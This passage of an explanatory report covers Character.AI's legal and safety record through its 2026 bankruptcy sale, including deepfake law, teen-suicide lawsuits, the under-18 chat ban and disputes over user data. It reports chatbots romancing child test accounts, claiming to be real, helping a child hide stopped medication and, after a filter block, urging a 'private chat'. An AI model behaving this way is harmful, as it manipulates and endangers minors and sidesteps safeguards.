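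Requiring a consent video, as Synthesia does, works best on a service where every avatar is supposed to be a real person. Character.AI could not simply have copied that rule, because most of its characters are fictional. (Fictional characters can still have owners, and Disney complained to Character.AI about the use of its characters in September 2025.) Character.AI could have required consent only when it detected a real face. That would have let users appear as themselves, but someone could still have avoided the check by disguising another person's photo as a drawing.

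### What US law covers

The Take It Down Act of May 2025, the main federal law on sexual deepfakes, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a report, as the AI security company Alice explains. This duty applies to services that mainly host what users post, so it very probably covers the Feed.

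The Act does not cover a fake video of a fully clothed teacher using a racial slur, or a text chatbot based on somebody's dead daughter. It punishes publishing an image or threatening to publish one, so a person who makes a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeps it private does not break this law.

Congress has considered two bills that would go further. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue those responsible. Neither appears to have become law.

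State laws fill some of the gaps. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice and likeness, famous or not. It can also make a tool's supplier liable, but only if the tool's main purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses, and AvatarFX had many other uses. California's likeness statute for living people mainly concerns merchandise and advertising, not cruel pranks. The state protects a dead person's identity only if it had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death, which would be hard to show for most murdered teenagers. Pennsylvania criminalised malicious deepfakes in 2024, according to 404 Media, but that did not prevent the Radnor case.

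A living person can sue for defamation if a video spreads a damaging falsehood about them. A clear watermark would weaken that claim, because viewers would be less likely to take the statement as fact. Suing the platform is harder, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for material that others provide. With AvatarFX, the user provides the photo and the words but the company's model produces the moving face, so a court might decide that the company helped create the video. The law on this is unsettled for tools that animate photos.

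Denmark proposed a more direct approach in 2025. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) describes planned changes to Danish copyright law that would protect people against realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice. Under a rule like that, a teacher could object to a convincing fake without having to show that it was sexual, that it advertised something or that anyone believed it.

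## Young users, the limit on chat and the sale of the platform, 2025–2026

The most serious allegations against Character.AI concern what its characters wrote to children. Juliana Peralta, 13, from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, and Sewell Setzer III, 14, from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. Both had talked at length with characters on the site. Character Voice came out in March 2024, Calls in June 2024 and AvatarFX in 2025, so none of them could have contributed to either death. The site already had a generic voice that could read replies aloud, but the public accounts of both cases are about typed messages.

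### The lawsuits

Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) begins by accusing AI developers of deliberately giving their systems humanlike qualities that blur fiction and reality. According to Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family, characters sent Sewell romantic messages, and one urged him to stay "loyal" by not engaging with other women. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, no meaningful safeguard took effect and the character kept returning to the subject.

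Garcia's lawyers also objected to voice calls, arguing that a bot that sounds human makes it even harder for a child to tell fiction from reality. But Calls launched four months after Sewell died, so this argument concerned the danger to other children.

The dates are less conclusive in the case of two Texas families, who filed their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence* (2024) that December. One mother said the site had exposed her 11-year-old daughter to sexualised content for two years. Character.AI introduced custom voices and calls during that time, but the best-known exchanges from the case were typed. The company responded that it had a separate model for teenagers that made sensitive or suggestive content less likely, Michigan Public (2024) reported.

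In May 2025, according to Futurism, a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case over the argument that the First Amendment protects what chatbots say. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families before any trial. No court decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm, or fully tested the evidence about text or the weaker argument about voice.

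Voice became part of the Setzer case only after Sewell's death. In March 2025 Garcia discovered that Character.AI was hosting a chatbot based on her son, and her lawyers found several more with a simple search. The bots used his name and picture, and the lawyers told Fortune (2025) that a call feature used his voice. By the time the article appeared, three of the bots were gone and a fourth returned an error message. People had already made text characters of dead teenagers, including Jennifer Crecente and Brianna Ghey, but with a cloned voice, strangers could also hear an imitation of Sewell speaking.

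### The September 2025 test

Two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, ran the most detailed outside test of how the platform behaved towards teenagers. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. They registered four accounts at the child's age. The fifth child was 12, so they registered her as 13, the minimum age, and told each character she was 12.

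The researchers chose ten characters for each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions, and talked to each character for 15 minutes. They then held longer conversations with the 26 characters that had offered their own ideas and expressed curiosity about the user. They counted 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours of conversation.

| Category | Harmful replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
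| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | A 34-year-old teacher confessed romantic feelings to a 12-year-old pupil |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Characters insisted that they were real people |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | A character suggested that a 13-year-old stage her own kidnapping |
| Mental health risks | 58 | Rey from Star Wars helped a 13-year-old hide that she had stopped taking medication |
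| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Characters responded sympathetically to racist or misogynist ideas |

That averages one harmful reply every four and a half minutes, but an average teenager would not have met them at that rate. The first round took only 12.5 hours, so about three-quarters of the time went to characters that the researchers had selected for being lively. The researchers also sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves to test the responses. They didn't report the total number of replies, so readers can't calculate what share was harmful.

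Still, a teenager would probably also drop the dull characters and keep talking to the lively ones. The rate also matters less when the failure is this basic. Characters pursued romances with the child even though the account and the conversation both gave the child's age. Filters stopped some explicit messages, but after one block, a character urged the supposed 12-year-old to move to a "private chat", although the conversation was already private.

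The test provides much less evidence about the effect of voices. The researchers found that some characters had very accurate copies of celebrities' voices, and they published recordings of characters based on the actor Timothée Chalamet and the singers Chappell Roan and Cynthia Erivo. They argued that such voices could make a conversation feel more real to a child and an abusive one more disturbing. This is plausible, but the count of 669 replies is based on the characters' words, whether or not anyone heard them spoken, and the researchers did not compare spoken and typed versions of the same conversation. They listed celebrities' likenesses and voices among the subjects for further research.

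Character.AI removed the user-made Chalamet and Roan characters. Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, said the groups had not consulted the company before publishing and had ignored that people use the site for fan fiction and role-play, according to Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI is dangerous for teens, experts say* (2025). A spokesperson called "grooming" a "harmful misnomer" because the exchanges were not between two humans. Ruoti also told the Washington Post that this type of testing "does not mirror typical user behavior".

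Ruoti had a point about typical use, but another part of the company's defence weakens its case. Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens* (2025) reports the company's argument that the test accounts should have triggered the extra protections for minors. If so, either the protections failed to switch on for accounts registered to children, or they were on and allowed these conversations.

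### The limit on chat

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower over the following weeks. They could still make videos and images with characters.

The company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers, even when content filters worked perfectly. This was a significant concession, because better filters can reduce bad replies but do not help if the long, intimate conversation itself is the problem. The reasoning also fits the four-week ChatGPT trial, in which heavier users did worse. A year later, Giella (2026) recalled in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI had called its approach "more conservative than our peers".

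The ban depended on knowing who was under 18. ParentsTogether Action found that, as of August 2025, the site relied on the birth date users typed in and did not verify it. With the ban, the company introduced its own model for estimating age from users' behavior on the site, along with outside services such as the identity-checking company Persona. Adults whom the software mistook for children could prove their age with a selfie or, if that failed, an identity document. This was an improvement on a typed birth date, but the model will miss some teenagers who write like adults, and checking doubtful cases means collecting face images and identity documents from people who came to the site to talk to fictional characters.

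Critics mostly welcomed the change but complained that it came late. Meetali Jain, the director of Tech Justice Law, said the company had not explained how it would protect privacy during age checks, or how it would address the effect on children who suddenly lost a companion they depended on. Jain also objected that the design features behind this dependence remained in place for adults.

The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in January 2026, argued that the ban covered only one feature and left other harmful ones open to minors. The Attorney General singled out Stories, a new feature that let under-18s set up interactive fiction with characters. Stories was more structured than free conversation, so it probably carried less risk of attachment, but still some. The Attorney General also accused the site of lacking parental controls, which is slightly overstated. Parents could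 receive a weekly email listing the characters their child talked to and the time spent with each, but only if the child added the parent's address in the settings.

The limit addressed the danger that the lawsuits described, since a 15-year-old could no longer hold a long conversation with a fictional boyfriend by text, or presumably by phone call. It did very little about the danger of AvatarFX, because that user could still upload a classmate's photo and try to get it past the filters.

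### From conversation to comics and drama

After shutting its youngest users out of chat, Character.AI put more effort into things that people watch or read. It produced the three microdrama series of July 2026 itself. In September it announced CAI-Image, a family of image models, in *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026). It built them by further training Qwen-Image, an open-source model from Alibaba, much as it had done with WAN 2.1 for TalkingMachines.

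The models generate images for a comics feature and for image tools inside chats. After one tap from the user, the app writes the image prompt from the conversation and adds pictures of the characters involved. The model can combine characters from different sources in one scene and style, and it supports 245 camera positions (five distances, seven horizontal angles and seven vertical ones). A separate manga model handles panels and speech-bubble text.

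The company's main aim was to keep a character recognisable in every picture. That is harmless for a cartoon pirate, but when a character's portrait is a photo of a real person, it does the opposite of the AvatarFX safeguard, which altered faces until nobody could recognise them. The announcement mentions no check for real faces.

It is unclear whether AvatarFX was still available by then. The September post never mentions it, and describes characters that people take "into comics, and soon into video", which is an odd way to describe a platform with a working video tool. It also presents a forthcoming feature, Animate Comics, as the first step towards letting creators make short story-driven videos. The company may have withdrawn AvatarFX or kept it running while losing interest in it, but there appears to be no public notice of a shutdown. The company still offered voice calls in May 2026,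 and there is no public sign that it dropped them later.

### Disney, from complaint to licence

Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025, accusing it of infringing copyrights and trademarks by hosting chatbots based on Disney characters. Disney also complained that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and dangerous to children. The test published that month had included chatbots of Disney's Rey and Eeyore. The Eeyore chatbot had told a lonely 13-year-old that the only two guests at her birthday party came to mock her. Character.AI removed the characters that Disney complained about.

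A year later, Disney was preparing to license Character.AI's technology. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the two companies had signed a services agreement by 18 September 2026, before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

The company needed a buyer because it was spending far more than it earned. According to a declaration to the bankruptcy court, computing cost it $10 million a month in 2025. Its best month of revenue, $5.3 million, would have covered only about half of that, before salaries and lawyers. By the time of the filing, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

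CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". It is unclear how much video contributed, because there appears to be no public breakdown of the company's computing costs. Video takes far more computing than text, but text chat for 20 million people is also expensive.

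### The auction

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. It chose a sale under section 363 of the bankruptcy code, which can transfer assets free of most claims against the old owner. In these sales, the company usually names an opening bidder, or "stalking horse", whose offer sets the minimum price for the auction.

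Disney took that role for the technology licence, at $20 million. Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million, for the platform itself. The LLC had been formed in Delaware only the day before. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the LLC's backer secret, but that the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid, and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

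The auction took place on 1 December, and Character.AI announced the results the next day. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The company would get the website, apps, brand, AI models and user data. Disney won its licence at the original $20 million. The licence is perpetual but non-exclusive, so others can use the same technology, and it excludes the app and users' chat histories.

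Disney has also said it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce, according to Harrison Dupré. This could affect safety as much as any clause about data, because the filters and complaint systems need people to run them, and Smirks and Pangs could take over the platform without many of those people. Its original $10 million contract required it to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer. Octave may well plan to recruit a new team but has not publicly described one.

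### What happens to users' data

State attorneys general began objecting before the platform had a bidder. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of these conditions in the template contract that Character.AI filed on 5 November.

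In the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, Character.AI made promises about consent, age checks and minors, but these lapse when the sale closes. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period after closing. The deal also required a court order letting chats and account data move without further consent from anyone and freeing the buyer of liability for earlier conversations, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026).

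A coalition of 42 attorneys general challenged these terms on 23 November. They counted more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats include conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and the company had linked them to users' profiles and IP addresses, and to risk scores for users it had flagged. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the buyer could resell the data and ignore requests to delete it. The coalition asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. It also noted that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. According to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the states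 had separately objected to Disney's licence.

Character.AI answered in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said the new owner would run the platform, and users' information had to move with it so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18, and any data associated with them, would not transfer.

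The company is right that an app without its users' accounts would be worth little to them or to the buyer. Leaving out minors' accounts also gives the states an important part of what they asked for, but it leaves gaps. Someone who was 15 in early 2023 is an adult now, and if the exclusion depends on a user's current age, everything they wrote as a child would transfer. The chats of a child who registered as an adult and got past the age checks would transfer too. The statement also doesn't explain what will happen to the excluded data, which the old company would still hold. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain high privacy standards, but its promise is in a press statement and is much weaker than a condition in a court order would be.

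*Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the assets on offer in November included account information, chat content, advertising data and all the AI models. Neither its summary of the assets nor the company's December statement mentions voice recordings, uploaded photos or generated videos, but these would probably transfer too. A character can keep its portrait and custom voice under a new owner only if the picture and either the voice recording or data derived from it are transferred. It is not publicly known whether the company kept the original recordings and photos or deleted them after use.

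The people in those files may never have had an account. If an adult user uploaded a picture of a 14-year-old girl, the picture would be data associated with an adult's account, so the exclusion for minors would not obviously cover it. The girl could not log in to delete it and probably would not know it existed. In their published arguments, the states concentrate on users and their chats, which is understandable given what those chats contain, but this leaves people like her without much protection.

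As of 6 December 2026, the court has not approved either sale. Judge Brendan Shannon will consider them at a hearing on 7 and 8 December and could add conditions on how the buyer handles data. The company expects to complete both sales around 31 December. If Smirks and Pangs does not go through with its purchase, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.
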